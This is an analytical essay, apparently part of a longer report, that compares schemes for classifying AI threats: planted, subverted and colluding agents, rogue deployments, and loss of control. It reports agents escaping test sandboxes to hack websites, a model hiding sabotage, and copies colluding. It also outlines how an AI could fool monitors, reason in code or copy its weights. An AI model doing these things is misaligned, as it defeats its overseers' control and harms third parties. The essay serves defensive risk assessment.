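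There is little research on the problem. Chu sorted 116 papers on agent security by the part of the system they concern and by how long the threat takes to appear. The category that includes hidden triggers in a model held six papers, up from two before the latest search. Chu also says that no benchmark in the survey tests for such delayed threats, but this seems to conflict with the survey's description of a benchmark covering eight kinds of hidden trigger. Either way, this literature doesn't show how often planted models reach customers.

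After an incident, a planted fault can look like misalignment that nobody intended, since the cause is in the model in both cases. Chu's survey puts the two in the same class by timing, then separates harm that somebody placed in the weights or training data from harm with no such origin. Who benefits from the mistakes can help tell them apart. If the bank's agent approves bad loans of every kind, it is probably just a poor judge of loans, but if its mistakes all favour one group of connected borrowers, the bank should suspect that someone arranged them.

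An agent can also have features of both planted and subverted agents. If an outsider corrupts an agent's memory, the agent carries the harmful goal into every new task, as a planted agent does, but its underlying model is still sound. The hospital could clear the memory and keep the model, whereas the bank would have to replace the model or have its developer retrain it.

### Colluding agents

The IAEA's insider guidance defines collusion as cooperation for an illegal or malicious purpose with another insider or with an external adversary. An agent could collude with copies of itself, a staff member, or someone outside the organization.

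A dishonest employee who wants help has to approach colleagues, any of whom may report him. If each independently has a 20% chance of doing so, he has about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of approaching four without being reported. Copies of a model, however, tend to respond alike to the same situation, so four copies may be little more likely to report a plan than one. Copies don't always act alike, since at least one of OpenAI's agents stayed out of the attack on Hugging Face, but even that one didn't tell a human.

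Copies can also do harm together without any agreement. If 200 agents each decide separately to hide the same kind of error in their reports, the effect on the company is the same as if they had conspired, but an investigator who searches only for communication between them would find nothing.

An agent and an employee working together can each do things the other can't. The employee can plug in a drive or sign a form, and the agent can search a million files overnight. When the agent's partner is an outsider, collusion is hard to tell from subversion. A subverted agent treats the outsider's text as part of its job, while a colluding agent pursues the outsider's aim, or an aim they share, knowing that its organisation would object. The agent's written reasoning may show which happened.

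Chu considers collusion between agents severely under-studied. The areas of the survey that cover coordination between agents, their suppliers and their governance, over long periods, account for only nine of its 144 classifications, or about 6%. Chu thinks these areas contain the most severe threats. One person did all the classifying, so the exact count means little, but it would have to be very wrong for these areas to be well studied.

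Planning for every possible conspiracy is impractical. A company with 30 kinds of agent has 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible groups of three, not counting groups that include staff. The IAEA sees the same difficulty with people, whose access, authority and knowledge combine in too many ways. It suggests evaluating the measures that hinder collusion in general, such as surveillance and dividing up access and information. For agents, that would mean testing whether one can pass messages or credentials to another, regardless of what the messages contain.

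### The design basis threat

Nuclear facilities plan for insiders and outsiders together using a design basis threat, a formal description of the adversaries that a facility's protection must be able to defeat. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, American regulations have contained one since 1979, and licensed operators must defend against it "with high assurance".

eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* first describes a violent external assault by trained attackers, whose attributes include knowledgeable inside help, either passive, such as providing information, or active, such as disabling alarms or joining the attack. It then lists an internal threat separately, along with vehicle bombs and cyber attack. The operator therefore has to plan for an insider both as the outsiders' accomplice and acting alone.

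The IAEA's model version is a form for governments to fill in. Besides the attackers' number, weapons and funding, it has entries for insider support, the kind of insider involved (an ordinary user, an administrator or an outside vendor), and whether the adversary can influence the supply chain. With little change to the wording, the two insider entries could cover colluding and subverted agents, and the supply-chain entry could cover planted ones.

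The hospital could use the same approach. Its assessor might put the chance that a criminal breaks into the network this year at one in 50, and the chance that the agent leaks records on its own at one in 100. Neither estimate covers a criminal who stays outside the network and sends the agent a letter that it obeys. That could be more likely than either, because it requires no break-in and no fault in the agent beyond believing the letter. The hospital would need a third entry for an outsider with the agent's help, alongside the other two.

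Such planning can be much more detailed. In *Nuclear Security Risk Analysis*, Hawila and Chirayath (2016) analyzed the paths an insider and an outsider could take together at a hypothetical facility and calculated the probability that guards would interrupt them.

The nuclear model relies partly on deterrence, which is unreliable with AI agents. The IAEA's insider guidance expects a passive insider to stop helping, and a non-violent active one to abandon the act, if he is likely to be identified. An assessor should instead assume that a colluding or subverted AI agent will carry on until something stops it. Governments' review cycles also look slow for AI agents. The IAEA gives 12 to 18 months as an example interval, with extra reviews after major changes, but a vendor may replace a model several times in that period.

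### Misalignment or misuse

Misuse is when a person directs an AI system towards harm. An assessor can sort mixed cases by asking whether the model has a goal its deployer did not intend, which would make it misaligned, and whether a person intended the harm.

| Case | Does the model have a goal its deployer did not intend? | Did a person intend the harm? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that altered the gym's bookings | Yes | No | Misalignment |
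| Agent that obeys a dishonest founder | No | Yes | Misuse |
| Subverted agent | No, it only follows the outsider's text | Yes | Misuse |
| Planted agent | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Copies colluding on their own initiative | Yes | No | Misalignment |
| Agent knowingly helping a criminal against its deployer | Yes | Yes | Both |

Subverted agents are the most disputable entry. Read literally, Pistillo and colleagues' definition of misalignment would include them, since the hospital never intended its agent to send out records. There is also a good argument for including them, because a well-aligned agent should recognise that a stranger's letter has no authority over it, and one that obeys the letter has something wrong with it. However, the same agent would have worked properly if the letter had been genuine, and calling it misaligned would suggest that its developer gave it a harmful goal, as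 in the planted case.

Published classifications differ on this point, though not in response to one another. Chu's survey excludes misuse of AI by humans but includes agents that outsiders have subverted, so it treats subversion as a weakness of the agent. Martin and Mercer's RUSI commentary gives subversion by hostile states or criminals as an example of AI systems causing harm intentionally. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate listed attacks through hidden instructions separately from "unintended or deceptive behaviour". Its classification is the closest of the three to the table.

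Planted agents raise a different problem, because the definition refers to the intentions of "developers or deployers" and these may conflict. If a criminal poisoned the training data, the model departs from what both intended. If the developer planted the fault, the model does what the developer intended and is misaligned only with the intentions of the bank that deployed it. The deployer's intention is the better standard for a threat model, since the deployer is the one at risk.

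The classification affects who has to answer for the harm. Calling an incident misuse directs attention to the outsider who caused it and to the deployer, who decided what the agent could read and access. Calling it misalignment directs attention to the developer. After the hospital's leak, the developer would have a reason to blame the letter, and the hospital would have a reason to blame the model. Both could be partly right, because the hospital let one agent read strangers' letters and open every patient's record, and the developer sold a model that couldn't distinguish the text of a letter from an order.

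Nuclear security assigns some of the responsibility in advance. The operator must be able to defeat the adversary in the design basis threat, while the state is mainly responsible for protection against anything beyond it, with the operator helping where it can. A hospital and its AI supplier could write a similar division into their contract, stating which attempts at subversion the model should withstand and which the hospital must block. This would be harder where several companies' agents work together. The Australian Signals Directorate warned in July that complex interactions between agents make accountability difficult to maintain, and the post on ISACA's site mentions chains of agents "with no single owner".

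The source of the goal may stay unknown for weeks, or permanently if nobody logged what the agent read. An assessor can still record the agent's access on the first day and start reducing it, but should leave the source of the goal blank until there is evidence. An early guess could lead the hospital to replace a sound model or keep using a planted one.

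## Sorting catastrophe scenarios

The hospital's assessor can wait for evidence because the leak has already happened, but people who plan for catastrophes have only scenarios. They sort these into groups so that each group gets a defence and somebody responsible for it, and so that gaps in the list become visible. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses "catastrophic" for widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths, and finds that existing ways of grouping these risks seem "fairly subjective". That matters in practice if two assessors would group the same scenarios differently, if a scenario changes group halfway through, or if every group calls for the same response.

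### Catastrophes with and without a rogue deployment

In his 2024 post *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, Buck Shlegeris proposed sorting AI catastrophes by whether they involve a rogue deployment. He imagines a developer whose model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe if nobody took precautions. The developer applies safety measures to every use of the model, including use by its own staff. For example, a weaker model that the developer trusts might review everything the stronger one does, and security controls might make the weights hard to steal. A rogue deployment is a running copy of the model to which these measures don't apply.

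Shlegeris uses "catastrophe" only for the end result that the developer finds unacceptable, such as an AI or another adversary starting a war or amassing great power. A model's escape from its data centre is only a step towards one. In a catastrophe with a rogue deployment, something first goes wrong while the safety measures are working, and a copy of the model starts running without them. That copy then causes the catastrophe. In a catastrophe without a rogue deployment, the safety measures stay in place throughout but do not reveal or prevent the harm in time.

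A rogue internal deployment runs on the developer's own computers. An agent that develops AI software might start an unmonitored copy of its own model there. An employee might do the same for personal gain, in a power struggle within the company, or out of laziness, by skipping the safety steps. Hackers who can't steal the weights might run the model there and use it remotely. A rogue external deployment runs on hardware the developer doesn't control, usually after somebody has taken the weights. Whoever runs it can train the safe behaviour out of it. The developer can shut down its own data centre to stop an internal copy, at great cost, but may not know where an external one is.

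Shlegeris asks about rogue deployments first because an AI might need far fewer actions to start one than to cause a catastrophe without one. An AI that isn't far beyond human ability would need a great many actions to cause a catastrophe, and the safety measures could catch any of them. Starting a rogue deployment might take one short program, if the AI already has access to the weights. Suppose monitoring catches one harmful action in 1,000, independently each time. An AI that needs 10,000 harmful actions would escape notice about once in 22,000 attempts. An AI that needs one harmful action to start an unmonitored copy would escape notice 99.9% of the time. Even a copy with ten chips for an hour could take thousands of unrestricted actions, which it might spend looking for a way to run for longer.

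Shlegeris then combines the three outcomes with three kinds of attacker. The first is a scheming AI, which secretly works against its developer while appearing to cooperate.

| Outcome | Scheming AI | Rogue staff | External attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rogue deployment | Slowly spoils safety research, manipulates opinion, or deceives a scientist into making something dangerous | Can do little more than an outsider, apart from using extra privileges | Trick the model into helping with a weapon, which is what most people mean by misuse |
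| Rogue internal deployment | Hacks the data centre it runs in | Retrain a private copy to remove its safe behaviour and run it unmonitored | Run the model inside the developer's systems and use it from outside |
| Rogue external deployment | Copies its own weights out | Take the weights | Steal the weights |

He adds that attackers can work together, and that a spy on the staff would very probably cooperate with people outside.

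The table gives the scheming AI its own column, so an assessor doesn't have to decide whether it is an insider or an outsider. But its position changes from row to row. In the first row, it does harm through work the developer gave it, as an insider does. In the second, it crosses an internal boundary. In the third, the escaped copy is no longer inside the company, so it has to break into the developer's systems or other people's like any outside attacker.

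Shlegeris guesses that defences against rogue staff and external attackers might mostly be enough against scheming AIs of roughly human ability. This is plausible for the lower two rows, where all three attackers are after the same thing and the same defences protect it. It is much less plausible for the top row, because a model that does most of a company's research could spoil all of it, while a disloyal employee can spoil one team's.

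A developer might also use the two kinds of catastrophe to structure its argument that a model is safe. It would have to show that, while the measures are in place, the AI won't directly cause a catastrophe and no rogue deployment will start. According to Shlegeris, people often give the first job to safety researchers and the second to security staff. He thinks safety researchers should take on both, because a scheming AI that writes a company's software would probably choose a rogue deployment as its best strategy.

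He allows for exceptions to the argument about work. An AI might find a trick that makes the monitoring model approve everything, or reason in a code that the monitor can't read. It might also cause harm in steps that are each too small to notice. A few actions might be enough if each has a very large effect. The most convincing example he has heard is an AI that corrupts its successor's training data. A developer that promises its customers strict privacy may also be unable to use its many chances to catch an attacker.

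### When a safety measure fails

A reader objected that it is hard to distinguish a safety measure that didn't work well enough from one that somebody subverted. If an AI finds a trick that makes the monitoring model approve everything, the monitor still runs but no longer protects anyone, so in a sense the safety measures are absent. The reader suggested asking separately whether a measure appears to be in effect, whether it is running as designed, and whether it actually makes the system safer.

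Shlegeris replied that the distinction depends on whether the model ends up running in a fundamentally different system from the one the developer designed. By this test, an unmonitored copy is a rogue deployment because the monitor is missing, but a system whose monitor has been deceived is not, because it still has the same parts connected in the same way. This is easier to check than whether a measure "works", since an engineer can compare the running system with its design.

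The reader accepted the clarification but still thought the two cases had something important in common, because the AI becomes much freer in both. He also questioned the assumption that each action gives an independent chance of detection. If an AI has found one kind of harmful act that the monitor always approves, doing it 10,000 times is hardly riskier than doing it once, and the one-in-22,000 figure no longer holds. This is a good objection to the claim that catastrophes without a rogue deployment are hard to carry out. It weakens the classification less, because the developer would still have to repair the monitor in one case and find and stop the copy in the other.

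In the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents got past the limits on their test environment, but OpenAI had started every run, on computers that it controlled and could switch off. By Shlegeris's test this was probably not a rogue deployment. An assessor could argue the opposite, because OpenAI had designed a system of isolated agents, and about 1,200 of them turned it into a connected group with a message board.

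OpenAI had also left out its products' safety filters for that test. Read literally, the definition would make any such test a rogue deployment. Shlegeris does count an employee who skips safety steps as a cause of rogue deployments, but in that case, unlike in a planned test, the company hasn't agreed to skip them. The definition therefore needs to count only the safety measures the developer meant to apply to that particular use.

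### Where other schemes put a misaligned AI

Most published schemes sort catastrophes by cause. Chin lists several, including one from 2023 by Hendrycks and colleagues that divides catastrophic AI risks into malicious use (an intentional cause), AI races (environmental), organisational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). "Internal" here means that the cause lies within the AI, in goals that people can't control, not that the AI is inside an organisation. The attack by the agents that broke into Hugging Face would have an internal cause in this sense, although the agents were external attackers to Hugging Face. An assessor who reads "internal" as "insider" will misclassify such attacks.

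*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes four areas of risk according to who, if anyone, intends harm. The researchers chose areas that call for different defences.

| Area | Who or what is at fault | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user who instructs the AI to do harm | Keep bad actors away from dangerous capabilities |
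| Misalignment | An AI that knowingly does harm its developer did not intend | Train the model better, then contain it in case that fails |
| Mistakes | Nobody; the AI doesn't realise it is doing harm | Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release |
| Structural risks | No single person, organisation or AI system | New norms and institutions |

Shah and colleagues' second line of defence against misalignment treats the AI system as an "untrusted insider", with monitoring and access control in case training hasn't produced an aligned model. For misuse, they want to keep people out, as companies do with outsiders. They warn that their risk areas are "not a categorization", since the areas overlap and don't cover everything. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it copy its weights out. This would be both misalignment and misuse, and Shah and colleagues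 would then use the defences for both.

In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2024) proposed abandoning the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argued that as AI systems become agents, people will misuse them by giving them a goal to pursue on their own, and what follows may look the same as if the AI had chosen the goal itself. He also thinks much of the technical work overlaps. Checking whether a model is waiting for a chance to act differently is similar to checking whether someone has planted a hidden trigger in it, and monitoring an AI uses many of the same tools as monitoring its users.

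Ngo puts more weight on where the AI is. He thinks a misaligned AI poses very different threats depending on whether it is on a lone server in the Bahamas, deployed by an AI company to a million people, or deployed throughout a major military. He would replace both categories with "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to take power illegitimately, whether humans or AIs are in charge.

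His examples support sorting by access. The lone server has to break into other systems to affect them, whereas the military has already given its AI access to important ones. But the coalitions bring back the problem he wanted to remove, because a coalition might be a terrorist group outside every institution or a clique within a government, and he admits he has no clear way to classify them. Ignoring who is in charge also causes problems after an incident, when the hospital has to know whether to replace its model or look for other agents that read the same letter.

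Chu argues that lists of attacks systematically misclassify an AI whose harmful goal emerged in training, because there is no outside adversary and so no attack to list. Chu calls this the "agentic insider threat" and compares it with an employee who has sincerely absorbed a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals. The employee is loyal, passes audits and does good work until something unusual happens.

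The criticism holds for lists of attacks and for parts of Chu's own survey. The survey's formal description places an adversary outside the system, in a partly trusted position, or in the supply chain, so Chu has to enter the agentic insider threat's position as "None". The survey also lists six kinds of actor who might betray the system, from developers to other agents, but not the agent itself.

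Chu goes too far in concluding that no test before deployment can detect such an agent. The conclusion follows from defining the agent as one that behaves correctly whenever anyone tests it. Real models are less consistent. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, hid its sabotage in only 11 of 20 test runs. The argument still justifies continuing to monitor an agent that has passed every test.

### Schemes based on loss of control

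Other writers sort scenarios by how badly people lose control of an AI system. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research reviewed 130 publications, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and defined three degrees of severity. A "deviation" causes some harm but is easy to contain, and costs less than about $1.4 billion, an American threshold for national-level events that they adjusted for inflation. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would. Only 12 of the 40 scenarios gave enough detail to estimate the economic cost, and of those, eight were bounded and four were strict.

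The degrees are meant to combine severity with persistence, which is how hard the harm is to interrupt. However, Stix and colleagues couldn't find separate figures for persistence, so they used the same cost estimate for both. Each scenario's position on both axes of their graph is

100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴),

where the last number, $550 trillion, is the cost they assign to extinction. The $1.4 billion threshold comes out at 62 and the cheapest scenario, at $30 billion, at about 71. All 12 points lie on a diagonal line, so the graph gives no information about persistence beyond what the cost already gives.

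A degree also doesn't indicate where the AI was. A war provoked by an unauthorised internal copy would be assigned the same degree as an equally costly war provoked by a stolen copy. The Hugging Face break-in would be a deviation unless its cost exceeded $1.4 billion. Stix and colleagues don't regard deviations as loss of control in the proper sense, though they say some could be early warnings of worse.

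Two other schemes sort scenarios by how control is lost. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), the International AI Safety Report separates active loss of control, in which AI systems evade or oppose human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions because of competition or trust. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates adversarial cases, in which an AI intentionally undermines human control, from accidental ones. It proposes an escalating response for adversarial cases and something like a circuit breaker, which stops a process quickly, for accidental ones.

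A circuit breaker suits one of that paper's accidental examples, in which many AI systems compete for resources so fast that they exhaust the energy supply or the money in financial markets before people can act. It suits another much less, in which people gradually come to depend on AI until they lose the skills to survive without it, because switching the AI off wouldn't solve the problem.

### The same eight scenarios sorted three ways

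Eight scenarios are enough to show where the main ways of sorting differ:

- Sabotaged safety research: an AI at its developer quietly spoils experiments, so the company releases a dangerous model that it believes to be safe.
- Flawed successor: an AI that prepares training data alters it, so the next model has the same harmful goals.
- Unauthorised internal copy: a coding agent starts an unmonitored copy of its model on the developer's computers, and the copy gradually takes over the data centre.
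- Stolen weights: hackers take a well-behaved model from its developer and use it to plan attacks.
- Mass manipulation: a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users gradually changes their political opinions, though nobody asked it to.
- Attack on a third party: agents in a test escape their sandbox and disable a power company's control systems while looking for something that would help them pass.
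- Subverted agent: agents at a central bank obey an instruction that an outsider has hidden in an invoice, and stop the country's payments.
- Gradual handover: companies and governments leave more and more decisions to AI systems that do as they are told, until people can no longer take the decisions back.

The last column uses the questions from the mixed cases, namely whether the owner gave the agent access and where its harmful goal came from.

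| Scenario | Insider or outsider | Rogue deployment | Access and source of goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotaged safety research | Insider | None | Granted; nobody chose the goal |
| Flawed successor | Insider, both the old model and the new one | None | Granted; nobody chose the old model's goal, but the old model planted the new one's |
| Unauthorised internal copy | Insider past an internal boundary | Internal | Granted to the original but not to the copy; nobody chose the goal |
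| Stolen weights | Outsider | External | Not granted; the thieves chose the goal |
| Mass manipulation | Neither fits well | None | Hard to say what access means; nobody chose the goal |
| Attack on a third party | Insider at the developer, outsider at the power company | Probably none | Not granted by the power company; nobody chose the goal |
| Subverted agent | Insider, working for an outsider | None | Granted; an outsider supplied the goal |
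| Gradual handover | Insiders that do nothing disloyal | None | Granted; no harmful goal |

Sorting by insider and outsider works well for the theft and the power company, as long as the assessor names the owner. But it groups the first three scenarios together, although a company would respond to them quite differently. It would repeat important experiments with another model to protect its research, and look for unauthorised computing jobs to stop an internal copy. Mass manipulation fits almost nowhere in this scheme, because the chatbot does harm through what it tells its users. It needs no access to anything they own, and public opinion has no security boundary for it to be inside or outside.

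Sorting by rogue deployment clearly separates out the copy and the theft, but it puts the other six scenarios in one group. The subverted agent fits badly there alongside the sabotaged research, because the bank's model might be sound and the bank mainly needs to control what its agents read. The gradual handover is in the group only because no copy escaped. Shlegeris describes the group as catastrophes that the safety measures failed to catch, but a gradual handover may not involve any act for them to catch.

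This scheme would help the bank little because Shlegeris wrote it for developers. A bank that rents access to a model never holds the weights, so almost none of its scenarios would involve a rogue deployment. The scheme also assumes that the developer keeps the weights private. If a developer publishes them, anyone can run the model without its safety measures, so the term "rogue" no longer identifies anything unusual.

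Of the three schemes, only sorting by access and source of goal gives the subverted agent its own group. But it puts the internal copy with the sabotaged research, because in both cases nobody chose the goal and the agent started with access that the developer had granted. An assessor who used only this scheme could overlook that nobody is monitoring the copy, which is the most urgent fact about it. The flawed successor needs two entries, one for each model. This is awkward but correct, because the developer has to fix both models, and someone who investigated only the new one might blame an employee for sabotage.

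Developers' own lists are similar. One of Anthropic's risk reports names eight pathways by which a model's sabotage could lead to catastrophe. Two of them are a persistent rogue internal deployment and a model that copies itself out and operates independently. The other six involve no rogue deployment, at least at first. They include poor work spread thinly over safety research, targeted sabotage of that research, hidden code weaknesses that would help later models, and poisoned training data.

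The last two pathways on that list take place in the research of other AI developers and in the decisions of major governments. The model would be an insider there too, but in organisations that Anthropic doesn't control. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview numbers only the first six and has a section for other pathways. Both lists cover what the model itself might do, so neither has a numbered pathway for hackers stealing the weights. A company that used such a list as its whole threat model would miss the fourth scenario, but the lists aren't meant to be used that way.

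### Judging the schemes

The verdicts in this table follow from the definitions and from the eight scenarios. They are not measurements.

| Way of sorting | Would two assessors agree? | Does a scenario stay in its group? | Does the group suggest a response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider or outsider | Usually, if both name the same owner | No, it can change with the owner and the time | Yes, but only for that owner |
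| Rogue deployment or not | Mostly, except where a measure has partly failed | It can move from "none" to a rogue deployment | Yes for the two rogue kinds, hardly for the rest |
| Access by source of goal | On access, yes; on the goal, only with evidence | The access can change, while the original source doesn't | Yes, especially for what to repair |
| Whose bad intent (Shah and colleagues) | Not for subverted agents | Usually | Yes, by design |
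| Degree of loss of control (Stix and colleagues) | Only after the event, if then | No, it can grow from one degree to the next | It suggests how much to prepare, but not how |

The subverted agent is the best test of whether classifications agree, because published work has sorted it in opposite ways. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) classifies it as an external threat because a malicious document from outside influences an internal agent. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) discusses compromised or misdirected agents that work under valid credentials as insider threats. Both describe the same kind of event, but the first sorts by where the instruction came from and the second by whose access did the harm. Recording access and goal separately would resolve the difference.

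Shah and colleagues' areas don't settle the case either. Their short definition of misuse doesn't quite fit, because the person who wrote the invoice isn't the bank's user. The harm looks like a mistake if the agent thinks the instruction is genuine, but it is misalignment if the agent somehow knows better. They define knowing very broadly, so that it includes cases where training has given the model an instinctive bias.

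Readers also differ over the degrees of loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* summarises the bounded degree as high in severity but low in persistence, whereas Stix and colleagues describe such events as difficult to contain. If specialists describe a category differently, assessors will probably sort scenarios into it differently.

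Two assessors could sort the same scenarios independently to measure how often they agree. Chu coded all the papers in the survey alone and lists the lack of this check among its limitations. Some agreement would come from chance. If two people labelled the eight scenarios at random, in proportions of six "none" to one of each rogue kind, they would still agree about 59% of the time (0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125²). With proportions of four insiders, two outsiders and two that fit neither, the figure would be about 38%. Seven agreements out of eight would therefore be less impressive for the rogue-deployment scheme than for the insider-outsider scheme.

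Whether a scenario stays in the same group matters most while it is unfolding. An AI that copies its weights out starts as an insider and ends as an outsider, so a plan written for only one of these covers only part of the incident. The rogue-deployment scheme handles this better because it describes the whole course of events, and the first rogue copy is a definite moment that a company can prepare for. Degrees of loss of control are the least stable groups. Stix and colleagues say that a scenario can cascade from one degree to another and that it may be hard to tell when people lost control. Assigning a degree during an incident therefore means predicting how the incident will end.

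Chu's test for the last criterion is whether two threats with the same label need different defences. If they do, the label will lead people to put defences in the wrong place. Chu applies the test to a widely used list of AI security risks, which puts two real incidents under the same heading, although one called for checking a tool's origin before installing it and the other for isolating what the tool returned. The group of six scenarios without a rogue deployment also fails the test badly, and so does "insider" when it covers both spoiled research and an unmonitored copy.

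A scheme that fails the test can still be useful, since an assessor can divide its groups further, but finer divisions are harder to apply consistently. Chin describes risks along seven dimensions, such as intent, whether humans or AIs are the source, and whether one agent or several are involved, and attaches countermeasures to them. Six of the dimensions have two values and one has three, which gives 192 possible combinations for the six risks Chin studies. A scheme that detailed can express almost any difference, but few assessors would agree on all seven entries.

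An assessor at a developer would do better to ask first whether a copy of the model is running, or could start running, without the intended safety measures. The answer determines how urgent the response is and whether switching off a data centre would help. The next question is what access each owner gave the agent, which determines who can withdraw that access. Where the agent's goal came from can wait until there is evidence, as in the hospital case. A company that only rents its AI can start with the access question.

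The gradual handover doesn't fit any of these questions, because it has no attacker. For a similar reason, Chin prefers the term "risk modelling" to "threat modelling", which implies that somebody or something is the threat when some AI risks have no clear one. Chin includes gradual loss of control among the six risks because it combines the seven dimensions in a distinct way and because more people now regard it as a credible threat. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain. The passive category in the International AI Safety Report and the structural area in Google DeepMind's scheme both cover the handover, although Shah and colleagues put structural risks outside the scope of their paper. A threat model needs a separate list for scenarios like this. Instead of an attacker and a boundary, each entry could record which decisions an organisation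 has handed to AI systems, who could take them back, and when somebody last tried to do so.

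## Ranking the scenarios

The gradual handover needs its own list, which leaves seven of the eight scenarios to rank. Assessors usually rank them by multiplying a guess at how likely each one is by a guess at how bad it would be. Nobody has much data for either number, so the ranking depends heavily on the kind of adversary the assessor has in mind.

### What each template moves up the list

Someone who pictures an external attacker worries about what could get out of the developer's systems. The weights are the most valuable thing there, so theft by hackers ranks at the top, along with a model escaping by copying itself to outside computers. Sabotage ranks lower because an outsider is rarely in a position to spoil a year of research. An unauthorised copy running on the developer's own machines also seems unlikely, since an outsider would have to break in before starting one.

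Someone who pictures a misaligned AI as an insider starts with the work the agent already does. An agent that runs experiments can sabotage them, and an agent that routinely starts computing jobs can start an unauthorised one. Escape ranks lower because an insider can do a great deal of harm without leaving, and sending the weights out is the step the company's ordinary defences are most likely to catch.

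Anthropic's risk reports mostly treat misaligned AI as an insider threat. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a summary of the company's August report, quotes a threat model about an AI with "access to powerful affordances within an organization", meaning that it can take powerful actions there. The August report lists the same eight pathways Anthropic used in February, most of which are kinds of sabotage. But it covers escape and persistent internal copies in a separate argument, and treats them as the most likely routes to irreversible harm.

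Companies that only rent AI have fewer scenarios to rank, because they hold no weights to steal. Most of them already seem to treat AI agents as an insider risk. In a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security company Trellix, 78% included AI agents and machine accounts in their definition of insider risk, according to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026).

### Few actions and many actions

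Shlegeris argues in *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* that a catastrophe takes many actions while starting a rogue deployment takes few. This is also a reason to rank scenarios by the number of actions they need. To gain power on a global scale, an AI would have to acquire great wealth, build weapons or influence huge numbers of people. But he thinks a model with access to its own weights might start an unmonitored copy with about twenty lines of simple Python. Rogue deployments should therefore rank high, even though starting one does no damage by itself.

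Shlegeris suspects that internal copies may be a bigger problem than external ones, mainly because he is optimistic about simple ways of keeping the weights in. A large model's weights make a very large file, so a developer can slow their theft by limiting how much data leaves the building. If the file were two terabytes and the limit ten gigabytes a day, sending it out would take 200 days. The limit doesn't affect an internal copy, which sends nothing out. In a later comment on his post, he kept to this view for developers worried about misaligned agents in their own offices. He makes one large reservation, that the danger depends on the access the agents need. He thinks internal copies are probably a big problem if the agents do research with direct access to the weights, but the problem may be small if they can work through a narrower interface.

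The blogger thezvi (2026) does not share his optimism about keeping the weights in. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi is unconvinced that Anthropic can reliably stop future models from copying themselves out, and sees no reason to expect that the harm would be contained if its most capable internal model escaped. Much depends on who maintains the upload limit. An agent would find it hard to change a limit that people set on separate equipment, but it could misuse its permissions to change one in software that the developer's agents maintain.

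The exceptions Shlegeris allows also affect the ranking, because in each one there are no longer many chances to notice the AI's misbehavior. In one of his examples, an AI that writes analyses for the CIA makes small errors that gradually lead the agency to recommend a foolish war. Corrupting a successor's training data may take only a few actions, so an assessor should rank a successor corrupted this way alongside the rogue deployments, even though no copy runs without its safety measures.

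### Harm that needs inside access

One reader accepted the argument about many actions as it applies to harm that anyone could attempt from outside, such as ordering the materials for a dangerous virus. Hostile people have long been free to try such things and have not ended the world so far, so these things are probably hard to do.

The same record provides little evidence about access that only insiders have. An AI that helps build its successor might leave a weakness in the code that lets somebody switch off the safety training later. It might poison the data, or propose a flawed plan for making the next model safe and then defend it against criticism. The next model would do the difficult part of the catastrophe. It might never leave the approved system, because the developer would have relied on misleading evidence that it was trustworthy. The reader accepted that these routes might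 also be hard, but saw no general reason to think so.

Invented numbers can show how much the difference in track record matters. Suppose 1,000 outsiders have seriously attempted some kind of catastrophe and all have failed. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the record rules out, with 95% confidence, any chance above about 0.3%. Now suppose only ten people have ever tried to misuse the kind of access an AI research agent has, and all ten failed. At the same confidence level, the chance of success could be as high as 26%.

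This supports giving extra weight to sabotage, the flawed successor and internal copies. We can be less confident about outsiders, because the record comes from people who had no capable AI to help them. Thieves who take a model's weights would have that help, so the past failures of hostile groups are a poor guide to what they could do with a stolen model.

### The chance of noticing

If a company has a chance *q* of noticing each harmful action, independently of the others, it notices at least one of *n* actions with probability

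1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If *q* is 2%, the company has an 18% chance of noticing something when the plan takes 10 actions and a chance of over 99.9% when it takes 500, so a long plan looks much less dangerous than a short one.

The word "independently" matters a great deal. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all the checks share a blind spot, such as a system that keeps no logs or a monitor that somebody has switched off. The company's chance of noticing is then

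0.9 × (1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ),

which can't pass 90% even if the AI takes a million actions.

Anthropic has had a blind spot of this kind. According to thezvi, agents in one of its evaluations had open access to the internet 141,006 times when they should have had none, and in three cases they hacked real websites. The company found out only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. If each occasion had independently had a one in 10,000 chance of alerting somebody, the chance that nobody would be alerted was less than one in a million. The occasions can't have been independent. Probably nobody was checking for internet access in a test that was supposed to have none.

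METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a search for blind spots in which a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors didn't see the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR thinks they would otherwise have caught the plan almost immediately, and that current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did. The most advanced models it studied still had to reason in ordinary language to solve hard problems, so a company that reads their reasoning as well as their actions has a much smaller blind spot. This advantage would disappear if future models could plan without writing anything down.

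Anthropic's August report uses a longer version of the same argument. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* breaks it into four steps: a model that did harm would probably try several times, many of the attempts would be monitored, the company would notice at least one, and it could then prevent the catastrophe. The formula covers only the third step. If each step were 90% likely given the steps before it, all four would hold about 66% of the time.

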